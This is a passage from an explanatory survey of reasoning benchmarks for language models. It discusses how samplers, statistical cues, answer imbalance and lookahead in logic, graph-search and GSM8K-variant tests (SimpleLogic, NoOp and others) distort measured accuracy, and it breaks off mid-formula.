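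Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, used a simpler arrangement. Their programs contain two or three chains of equal length, each starting from a noun. In one version, the starting lines of all the chains come first in random order, then all the second assignments, and so on. The answer is always on one of the first two or three lines, whatever the depth, but its distance from the query still grows with depth. In a second version, they merged the chains at random.

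They tested 13 pretrained language models, which had to answer without writing out any steps. With three chains, the models could follow only 1.4 to 3.6 assignments with at least 80% accuracy. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 83.5% on chains of three assignments, 54% on four and 41.5% on five. Guessing among the three nouns gives 33%.

Jin and colleagues then trained a small add-on at one layer of Qwen3-8B and left the rest of the model unchanged. With two chains in the first arrangement, accuracy at 24 assignments rose from 15.5% to 99%. Merging the chains at random lowered accuracy at that depth to 76.5%. Adding a third chain lowered accuracy to 58%, even with only 16 assignments. The number of distractor chains and the order of the lines therefore still strongly affected accuracy after training.

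The add-on was trained on such chains, so it may have taught the model part of the skill, but most of the ability seems to come from pretraining. Jin and colleagues applied the same procedure to successive versions of another model, OLMo. With the add-on, OLMo could follow 10 assignments after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and 24 after 336 billion. Without it, both versions could follow fewer than two.

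## Logical deduction: equal depth, different samplers

In the variable-tracing programs, the sampler linked depth to position even though every depth had the same number of items. The sampler's effect is clearer in logical deduction, where two samplers can produce the same kind of problem at the same depths, yet a model can be nearly perfect on one set and close to guessing on the other.

### Facts, rules and a query

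Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on a class of problems they call SimpleLogic. Each problem has some facts about a person, a list of if-then rules and a query. The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" if it doesn't. Here is an invented example:

- **Facts:** Alice is calm. Alice is brave.
- **Rules:** If calm, then kind. If kind and brave, then honest. If honest and tall, then proud.
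- **Query:** Is Alice honest?

A general algorithm called forward chaining solves every problem of this kind. In each round, it adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all known. Here the first round adds "kind" and the second adds "honest", so the answer is "true" and the depth is two. If the query were "proud", the answer would be "false", because nothing supplies "tall".

The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and the adjectives' meanings don't matter. There are up to four times as many rules as adjectives, each rule has one to three conditions, and depth runs from 0 to 6. A false query has no proof, so Zhang and colleagues define its depth as, roughly, how far a backward search from the query gets before it fails.

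They also proved that BERT can represent forward chaining, by constructing suitable weights by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a list of up to three conditions and a conclusion, each with a truth value. Every later layer runs one round of forward chaining. Its attention heads copy truth values from conclusions to matching conditions, and the rest of the layer marks a conclusion as true if all its conditions are true.

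The copying is approximate, but the errors don't build up. A true condition receives a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other condition receives at most 0.2. Three true conditions therefore add up to at least 2.4, while two true ones and a false one add up to at most 2.2, so a threshold between these sums restores an exact answer. The hand-built BERT, which has 12 layers, solved every problem up to depth 10. Parameters that solve these problems therefore exist, although this result doesn't show that training will find them.

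### Two samplers and four results

Drawing problems uniformly from the whole class would make a poor dataset, because over 99.99% of them would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other samplers:

- **Rule-first.** The sampler chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to include, draws them at random, picks a query and then computes the answer.
- **Label-first.** The sampler arranges the adjectives in layers and marks each one true or false. It then draws rules that agree with these labels, and uses the true adjectives in the first layer as the facts.

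According to Zhang and colleagues, either sampler can produce every problem in the class. They drew 80,000 problems per depth from each sampler and trained one BERT model on each sampler's problems. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
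| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 | 88.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 66.5 |

The model scores at least 95.5% on rule-first problems at every depth, but only 57.3% on label-first problems at depth 6. A tester who used only rule-first problems might therefore conclude that the model can follow six steps of deduction. The label-first mean of 88.2% also obscures the drop, because it includes near-perfect scores up to depth 2.

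In the opposite direction, accuracy falls to 53.0% at depth 2 but rises to 69.2% at depth 6. The answers must depend on something else that varies with depth, as with the variable-tracing model that seemed better at longer chains.

This second failure has another possible cause. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) describes a version of the label-first sampler in which every derived adjective has at least one rule whose conditions all come from the layer just below. That version could not produce the example above, where the only rule for "honest" combines a fact ("brave") with a derived adjective ("kind"). Some rule-first problems may therefore have structures that the label-first model never saw in training. The rule-first sampler has no such gap, so the drop from 95.5% to 57.3% is the cleaner evidence.

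A BERT model trained on a mixture of both kinds of problem scored between 95.6% and 99.9% at every depth on new problems from the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then changed the label-first sampler slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs. On these problems, the model's accuracy was 98.1% at depth 0, 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

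Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to statistical features, which are simple properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One example is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a query provable, which changes the answer from "false" to "true", but it can never make a provable query unprovable. Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true", unless the sampler offsets this.

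In the rule-first data, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. Answering "true" whenever a problem has more than 40 rules is therefore a partial heuristic that involves no deduction. The average length of the rules is another cue, because a rule with three conditions is harder to trigger than a rule with one.

Such cues can differ between samplers. Vompa and Tammet generated their own problems with both samplers and measured how strongly various features correlate with a "true" answer, on a scale from −1 to 1.

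| Feature | Rule-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Number of times the query's adjective appears | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| Rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |

A model may learn from rule-first data to answer "true" when the query's adjective appears often, but this won't help it on label-first data. Relying on the number of rules per fact will mislead it there. These correlations remained even though Vompa and Tammet had equal numbers of true and false problems at every depth.

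Zhang and colleagues argue that features like these arise in any data not designed to prevent them. They expect "true" to become more likely as facts are added, by the same reasoning as for rules. The negative correlation in the label-first column shows that the way a dataset is built can accidentally reverse this tendency.

### Balancing one feature, or all of them

A single feature is fairly easy to neutralise. For each number of rules, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems with the more common answer until half the answers were "true". But this removes most of the problems with many rules. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only 339 would remain. To keep the original mix of sizes, they had to generate more problems first. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the more common answer, the number of problems they must generate for each one they keep is

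k = 0.5 / (1 − p).

For 80 rules, p is 0.927 and k is about 7. The data was balanced up to 80 rules, which covers 90% of the problems, by generating ten times as many problems as needed. This took 20 hours on a 40-core computer, and going up to 110 rules would have taken over 200 hours.

At depth 6, the original rule-first model scored 88.3% on the balanced problems, down from 95.5%. Zhang and colleagues write that only its use of the rule count can explain the drop. That is a little too strong, because the balanced problems are probably somewhat harder in themselves. A model trained on the balanced data also did worse on them, scoring 94.4% against 97.0% on the ordinary problems, but the original model's drop was almost three times as large. Training on balanced data, which removes this one cue, also raised accuracy on label-first problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, though the model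 was still far from a general algorithm.

Balancing several features together quickly becomes expensive, because a combination of features predicts the answer better than any of them alone.

| Rule-first problems with | Share "true" | Problems to generate for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, the same rule length and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

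Each added feature moves p closer to 1 and makes k larger. In the extreme case, the feature is the complete list of facts and rules, which determines the answer, so p is 1 and no amount of sampling can balance it. A tester can at best remove cues that are simpler than the deduction, and nobody can list all of those.

Discarding problems is also wasteful, though samplers that choose the difficulty directly avoid some of the waste, as with the graph problems in the next section. Instead of discarding problems, Vompa and Tammet edited each one so that its answer changed while counts such as the number of rules stayed nearly the same, much like the paired car-wash scenarios described earlier. In their rule-first data, this reduced the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of rules that conclude the query from 0.49 to 0.13.

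They then trained small Transformers on equal numbers of rule-first problems, either with or without such edits. Average accuracy on label-first problems over three runs was 76.9% without the edits and 85.1% with them, although the runs without edits varied widely. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that more complex cues remain. Their results weaken the claim that joint balancing is infeasible but don't refute it.

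### Models that write out the steps

Zhang and colleagues concluded in May 2022 that learning to reason from data is difficult, after testing a model that answers without writing intermediate steps. They argued that the result extends to other neural networks, but later work suggests that written steps make a large difference.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, trained a ten-layer Transformer on rule-first problems with written solutions that forward-chain one fact at a time. It scored 100% on new rule-first problems and 99.9% on label-first ones. A similar model trained to answer directly did much worse. The problems were smaller than in the 2022 study, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules. György and colleagues emphasise that 99.9% does not meet the standard they argue for, which is being right on every input.

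Vompa and Tammet used larger problems and balanced the depths. They trained eight-layer models on rule-first problems of depth 0 to 6, with up to 30 adjectives, and tested them on label-first problems. The improved models in the table below combine the edited problems with two other changes. They can process the whole problem in both directions, and they train on direct answers and written steps together.

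| Model | Depth 0–6 | Depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, standard training | 56.8% | 48.2% |
| Direct answer, improved training | 85.7% | 62.7% |
| Written steps, standard training | 81.1% | 64.9% |
| Written steps, improved training | 97.4% | 87.1% |

Writing out steps helps a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general algorithm. When the test problems had up to 60 adjectives as well as depths of 7 to 12, the best model in the table scored only 60.8%. Models can also learn to answer directly and reliably within the training range. On problems up to depth 6, models with 128 layers that answered directly matched those that wrote out steps.

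Both studies taught the model the algorithm through written solutions, so they don't show that a model can discover it from questions and answers alone. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) addresses this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers without showing it any solutions. A Transformer trained on chains of at most four steps also solved chains of up to 11. This result requires enough simple examples in the training data.

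The 2022 conclusion therefore holds up best for models that are trained only on final answers and must respond immediately. Vompa and Tammet found that even pretrained open models with about 30 billion parameters fell to about 50% accuracy on label-first problems from depth 2 onwards when they answered directly. With written steps, one of these models, Qwen 3, stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem.

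### A benchmark with one answer per stratum

A heuristic doesn't even need to look at the problem if the correct answer never changes within a stratum. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models on chains of if-then rules between meaningless names. The models had to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The benchmark has three parts:

| Part | What varies | Correct answer | Seven instruction-tuned models | Always answering "True" |
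|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 to 128 rules in the chain | always "True" | 100% at 128 rules | 100% |
| Distractors | 1 to 128 irrelevant rules, with a chain of 4 | always "True" | 80% to 100% at the highest number tested | 100% |
| Contradiction | A premise that conflicts with a chain of 5 | always "Indeterminate" | 0% to 0.3% | 0% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty for these models is contradictions, not long chains. But a program that always prints "True" would have almost the same pattern of scores as the seven instruction-tuned models, which give short answers without writing out their reasoning. The scores of one of these models, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, match such a program's exactly, including 0 out of 320 on contradictions.

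Some of the other models can't always be following this rule, because a constant "True" would have made no errors, while Llama 3.1 8B got 2 of 20 items wrong with 32 distractors and Phi-4-mini got 4 of 20 wrong with 128. These models may follow the chain and ignore the contradiction, or they may favour "True". The benchmark contains almost nothing that could distinguish these explanations.

A third explanation is that the models interpreted the task differently. The prompt has no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer.

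The results are more informative for the nine reasoning-oriented models, which can write out their steps before answering. At 128 rules, for instance, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss got every valid item and 72.5% of the contradictions right, so it can't be giving one answer to everything. But it could still be using a cue, because in the published examples a premise such as "X2 is false" appears only in the contradiction part. A model that answered "Indeterminate" whenever it saw such a premise would do well without noticing any conflict. Adding a negative premise about an irrelevant name to some of the "True" items would expose this heuristic.

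Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the three parts differ in their correct answers and in chain length, and they say that balanced answers and varied prompts are needed to tell the explanations apart. For the depth part, a tester could use three versions of each chain:

- The complete chain, for which the answer is "True".
- A chain in which one rule in the middle leads to an irrelevant name instead, which makes the answer "Indeterminate".
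- A chain whose last rule concludes that the queried name is false, which makes the answer "False".

With equal numbers of each version, a model that always gave the same answer would score one third at every length. To score 100% at 128 rules, a model would then have to distinguish complete chains from broken ones.

### Balancing answers inside every stratum

A model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy equal to that answer's share of the stratum. If the share varies between strata, a model that merely prefers one answer will seem to get better or worse at the task. Balancing the answers across the whole test doesn't prevent this, so the tester has to balance them within every stratum.

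ProofWriter, a widely used benchmark of facts and rules, shows how the definition of depth can cause the problem. A question whose answer is "unknown" gets the depth of its deepest failed search. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that the share of "unknown" answers therefore falls from 69% at depth 0 to 3% at depth 5. A model that always answered "unknown" would appear to reason well at depth 0 and fail almost completely at depth 5. The paper corrects this by drawing equal numbers of true, false and unknown items at each depth.

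The imbalance can be just as large between training and test sets. In one part of the benchmark in *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), 99.0% of the training statements are true, compared with 14.3% of the test statements, which have longer proofs. A model that had learned only to answer "true" would seem unable to handle longer proofs. The paper therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true statements and accuracy on false ones. A constant answer scores 50% on this measure.

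Balanced accuracy can't correct for a stratum in which every question has the same answer. The Logic Chain benchmark has this problem, and so does Multi-LogiEval, where every question at depth 5 has the answer "yes", according to *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026). The only remedy there is to write new items.

The answers need to be balanced within each depth as well as across the whole test. *Prove What You Can* (2026) uses 225 ProofWriter items, with 45 at each depth from 1 to 5 and 75 for each of the three answers. Those totals would be the same if all 45 items at depth 1 were "unknown" and all 45 at depth 5 were "true". To rule this out, each depth needs 15 items with each answer.

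The same applies to cells when a test varies several features. *QMFOL* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,880 logic problems with four depths, four widths, five numbers of distractors and three answers. If these are fully crossed, there are 240 cells with only 12 problems each. Even with 20 problems, a score of 95% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to 99%, so a tester who balances every cell also needs a much larger test.

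## Graph search: path length is not the depth that matters

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) chose each problem's difficulty first and then built a problem to match, whereas Zhang and colleagues discarded most of their logic problems to balance one cue.

The task uses a directed graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way edges. Each item contains the edges in random order, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and the model must give the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. This is equivalent to choosing the first step of a simple proof, where each edge is a rule such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur".

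The obvious measure of difficulty is the length of the path. But even a long path requires little search if the wrong turnings end quickly. Saparov and colleagues therefore use the lookahead:

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

Here |P| is the number of edges on the path to the goal, and the Sᵢ are the wrong branches, which share only the start with that path. A model can find the right first step by following the path to the goal or by following every wrong branch to its end. The lookahead is the length of the shorter of these two searches.

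### Two graphs that differ by one edge

The two invented graphs below each have 11 vertices, 10 edges and a five-edge path from S to G. The edge into w comes from G in the first graph and from v in the second.

```
Lookahead 1:   S → a → b → c → d → G → w → x → y → z
               S → v

Lookahead 5:   S → a → b → c → d → G
               S → v → w → x → y → z
```

The wrong branch in the first graph is one edge long, so the lookahead is min(5, 1) = 1. The partial heuristic "step to the neighbour that has an outgoing edge" is enough here. It picks a because v is a dead end, and it would also work if the goal were 500 edges away. In the second graph, both neighbours have outgoing edges, so the heuristic can't distinguish them. The branches look alike until the fifth step, so the lookahead is min(5, 5) = 5.

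More generally, a rule that searches k steps and then guesses is right on every item with a lookahead of at most k. Its coverage depends on the distribution of lookaheads in the test, not on path lengths.

### Three samplers

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs with up to 41 vertices:

- **Naive.** The sampler puts the vertices in a row, gives each one edges from one to four earlier vertices, and picks the start and goal at random.
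- **Star.** Several branches of equal length lead out from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.
- **Balanced.** The sampler picks a lookahead, builds a path of that length and adds at least one wrong branch that is no shorter. It then adds other vertices and edges, so that the start doesn't stand out as the only vertex with nothing leading into it.

The largest possible lookahead is 20, because the start vertex and two branches of 20 use up all 41 vertices. The balanced sampler makes every lookahead equally common. Naive graphs almost always have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and Saparov and colleagues call values above 6 "astronomically unlikely". As with long cascades in random sums, an ordinary random test would contain almost none of the large-lookahead graphs that matter.

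They trained small six-layer Transformers on 883 million examples each and tested them at every lookahead on new graphs from all three samplers.

| Training graphs | Result |
|---|---|
| Naive | Low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even some that occurred in training, such as 5 |
| Star | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naive ones |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph |
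| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Also succeeded at 13 and 14, but not beyond |

In the second row, the star-trained model did worse on naive graphs than on balanced ones, even though naive graphs need less search. Errors here can therefore come from a change of sampler as well as from lookahead.

### A correct procedure with a limited range

The results in the last row look like those of a heuristic that happens to work up to 14 steps. To find out how the models searched, Saparov and colleagues altered individual vertex names, positions and attention weights, and traced what information each step of the computation depended on.

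They found a procedure they call path merging. For each vertex, the model keeps a record of the vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges records that overlap. In a chain from vertex 1 to vertex 9, after one merge, the record for vertex 1 extends to vertex 2, and the record for vertex 2 extends to vertex 3. Merging these two extends the first record to vertex 3, and further merges extend it to vertex 5 and then vertex 9. The range can double with every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 32 steps.

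This procedure explained almost all of the examples they analysed in the trained models, and they did not find it in an untrained model. They acknowledge that the models may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

Path merging searches correctly, but a fixed number of layers limits its range. The models also didn't use their full range, because many merges failed to combine the largest records available. Saparov and colleagues point out that training gave the models no reason to combine them, since they had more layers than they needed. This would explain why the model trained up to lookahead 12 failed at slightly larger lookaheads. A sudden failure beyond some size therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model uses a heuristic.

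Failure well within a model's range is much better evidence. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a related task, in which a model must predict whether a path joins each pair of vertices. The paper proves that a simplified Transformer with L layers can solve every graph in which connected vertices are at most 3^L steps apart. If its weights can't be negative, no such model can solve every graph beyond that limit. In the experiments, simplified models with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, but not on more distant pairs.

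Ye and colleagues also trained standard two-layer Transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. These models got almost every new random graph completely right. But they got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices, or two separate groups in which every vertex was joined to all the others in its group. Connected vertices are up to nine steps apart in the chains but only one step apart in the groups, so a limited range can't explain the failure on the groups. Ye and colleagues attribute such failures to a heuristic that treats two vertices as connected if both have many edges.

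According to their analysis, training graphs that exceed a model's range encourage this heuristic, because the model can't solve them by searching. When they trained only on graphs within range, both the simplified and the standard models learned the exact algorithm.

### One real choice in a long answer

The length of a written solution can also mislead during training. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used star graphs but asked for the whole path. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later vertex on the path has a single edge leading onwards.

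Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which means they learn to predict each part of an answer while seeing the correct earlier parts instead of their own guesses. On star graphs, a model can then predict the next vertex by finding the previous one in the list of edges and copying the vertex it leads to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat. It gives the right answer for every vertex except the first, so once a model has learned it, only predicting the first vertex can still train it to search.

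Bachmann and Nagarajan's models fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d branches, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, the same rate as random guessing. When the researchers then put them on a randomly chosen branch, the models almost always followed it to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Scoring each vertex separately would hide most of this failure. With two branches of ten edges, the cheat gets the first vertex right half the time and the other nine right every time, provided the model sees the correct earlier vertices. That makes 95% of the vertices correct but only 50% of the complete paths. The tester has to give the first vertex its own stratum to see the problem.

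The models could learn the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards from the goal, a direction in which no step involves a choice. Later researchers also traced the failure to the training method. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) attributes it to excess supervision and presents several ways to train the same kind of model successfully. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on graphs with two branches stayed at 50% under ordinary training, however much data they used. Training the model to predict two vertices at a time raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

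Huang and colleagues also used binary trees, where every step requires a choice and the cheat no longer works. On these trees, ordinary training improved with more data and larger models. Predicting several vertices at once still worked better in most settings, so the cheat is probably not the only obstacle.

### Whether larger models search further

Saparov and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not lead to robust search. On graphs of 31 vertices, larger models didn't consistently need less training to find the solution. With model size fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. They allowed that much larger models, or training that starts with easier problems, might do better.

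The number of layers doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a Transformer with k layers, for any k of at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move of a search. That is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. The six-layer models of Saparov and colleagues managed 20, so the formula isn't an upper limit. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The proof that training can find a solution covers a two-layer model that has a fixed first layer and searches one step at a time without looking ahead.

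Finding such a solution can be very hard when all the training problems are equally deep. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each model on star graphs with branches of a single length and asked only for the first vertex. A small Transformer learned to search three steps ahead, and the much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to search five. GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt with examples, reached seven with its written reasoning turned off. Their criterion was lenient, because a model only had to beat guessing for at least one number of branches.

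Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet some models trained on shorter branches could handle up to eight steps, so they could search further than they could learn to from scratch. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on longer branches, 95% of its wrong answers were vertices further along the correct branch. It had apparently traced the path back from the goal and stopped too early, whereas a model that was guessing would often have picked the wrong branch.

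Xu and colleagues argue that the balanced sampler made learning easier by mixing shallow and deep problems. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, which Saparov co-wrote, extended this idea by raising the maximum lookahead in stages. Trained this way, Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. With the same amount of compute but without stages, it stalled at about 45%.

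With this method, model size did matter. The table shows results for four pretrained Pythia models. The ceilings come from fitting a curve to each model's progress.

| Parameters | Lookahead reached with equal computing | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9 | – |
| 410 million | 44 | 51 |
| 1.4 billion | 58 | 82 |
| 2.8 billion | 94 | 235 |

The 2024 conclusion therefore doesn't hold for pretrained models with staged training. It may still hold for small models that learn from random weights, because the later paper compares sizes only among pretrained models. The highest ceiling in the table is also uncertain, since the largest model had reached only 133 when training ended. The ceiling also depends on more than size. Qwen3-0.6B has fewer than half as many parameters as the 1.4-billion Pythia model, but its estimated ceiling was 324. That estimate fell to 120 when training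 started from random weights.

All these limits apply to models that must answer immediately. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards before answering, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

### Large graphs that need little search

A benchmark can look hard because its graphs are large, even though they require almost no search. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, examined the hard part of NLGraph, whose random graphs have at least 26 vertices and include each possible edge with a probability of at least 0.3. The average path length in a random graph with N vertices and edge probability p is approximately

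(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 0.5.

For N = 26 and p = 0.3, this gives 1.8. The lookahead can't exceed the path length, so it averages at most about 1.8.

Two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, found complete paths in 99% and 96% of these graphs. Rameshkumar and colleagues then built new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800. Accuracy fell to zero, most sharply at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, or at smaller lookaheads if there were more branches. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that there was no path, its written reasoning usually showed that it had overlooked an edge partway along and then continued correctly down the wrong branch. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models were using a shallow heuristic.

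When the task on the same problems was to give only the next step, accuracy often levelled off near 1/2 with two branches and 1/4 with four. These are the rates for random guessing, so a tester who varies the number of branches has to compare each score with the guessing rate for that number.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested chains, in which every vertex has only one edge leading onwards. The lookahead of a chain is always 1, but the models still failed to write out the full path when the chain was very long. They were nearly perfect when the edges were listed in the right order. They evidently struggled to find each edge in a shuffled list, which a next-step question doesn't require.

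The computation that an item forces therefore depends on the question as well as the graph:

| Graph | To name the next step | To write the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 500 edges | read one edge | find 500 edges in turn |
| Path of 500 edges, wrong branch of 1 | search 1 step | search 1 step, then find the remaining edges |
| Path of 500 edges, wrong branch of 500 | search 500 steps | search 500 steps, then write the path |

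All three written solutions are 500 edges long, so a stratum based on that length would mix very different problems. Testers should group items by the computation they require, which means finding the procedure that reliably solves each one with the least computation. That procedure may not be the one the tester had in mind. For example, a star graph with two-edge branches has a lookahead of 2, but the correct first vertex is the one with an edge to the goal. Xu and colleagues left such graphs out for this reason.

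A tester can then separate search from length by varying one at a time. In the first set of graphs, every path is 12 edges long and the longest wrong branch ranges from 1 to 12 edges, so the lookahead also ranges from 1 to 12. In the second set, the longest wrong branch is always 3 edges and the paths range from 3 to 12 edges, so the lookahead stays at 3. On next-step questions, a model limited by its ability to search should get worse as the lookahead grows in the first set and stay about level across the second.

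## Arithmetic word problems: changed numbers and added distractors

In the graph tasks, a tester can set the length of every wrong branch. Testers have less control over word problems in everyday language, but they can take an existing problem and make one change at a time. Changing the numbers preserves the solution steps, and adding an irrelevant sentence preserves both the steps and the answer.

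Most of these tests start from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school math problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It has been public since 2021, so models may have seen its test questions in training.

### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 GSM8K problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. They varied the sentence's topic, the person it mentions and the size of its number, so the resulting test, GSM-IC, has many versions of each problem.

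The main model tested was Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, which wrote out its steps. It solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. It got every altered version right for only 6 of the 100 problems.

Both comparisons exaggerate the effect. The sample has about 40 versions of each problem, so a model that made random errors on 5% of items would get every version right for only 13% of the problems (0.95⁴⁰). The 95% baseline is also too high, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Codex solved about 60% of a larger GSM8K sample. Some of the successes on the 100 problems were probably lucky, and any change of wording might have turned them into errors.

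Comparing different kinds of added sentence largely avoids both difficulties, because every kind uses the same base problems.

| Feature of the added sentence | Codex's accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the problem's topic / on another topic | 63.1% / 80.7% |
| About a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem / about a stranger | 68.3% / 76.6% |
| Number of similar size to those in the problem / of very different size | 70.2% / 74.6% |

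The topic mattered most. Codex also did better when the prompt allowed it to ignore irrelevant information (77.8%), and better still when Shi and colleagues took the most common of 20 answers (88.1%). Some of the errors therefore came from how they prompted the model and chose its answer.

### New numbers, extra clauses and empty statements

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. It also has harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp, where each problem includes a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 25 models tested.

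| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement (NoOp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a problem exposes a model that has memorised the answer, but not one that has memorised the sequence of operations, because the same operations still work on the new numbers. Adding clauses exposes this second heuristic by changing the required operations, though it also makes the problem itself harder.

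NoOp leaves the correct operations unchanged but adds an irrelevant statement that can prompt a model to perform an extra one. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Solved examples in the prompt had helped Codex on GSM-IC but were much less effective here. Some models did no better even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement.

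Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead replicate steps from their training data. The NoOp errors suggest a heuristic like "turn every number into an operation". But GPT-4o still solved 63% of the NoOp problems, so it can't have followed such a rule every time.

Some of the problems may also be ambiguous. In one, someone buys ten loaves and ten muffins, plans to donate some of each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably think it matters. Testing people on the problems, as was done for HANS, would show how common such readings are.

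### Whether the drops with new numbers were real

The NoOp drops are large, but many of the drops with new names and numbers are small enough to be due to chance. Gemma 2 9B's drop of 7.9 points shows why researchers disagreed about this. Its scores on the 50 sets of new problems had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.0/√50, or 0.42 points. The drop is almost 19 times that standard error. Using this kind of test, Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for most models.

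This calculation treats the original 87% as exact, but that score comes from only one version of each question. If every question were equally hard for the model, the 87% would have a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13/100), or 3.4 points, and the drop would be only 2.3 standard errors. If instead the model could solve some questions in every version and others in none, the choice of version would add no error. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a true reasoner would behave this way, but concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

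A mixed model can estimate from the data where a language model lies between these extremes. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, fitted one to each of 20 of the original 25 models:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + βV + u_q

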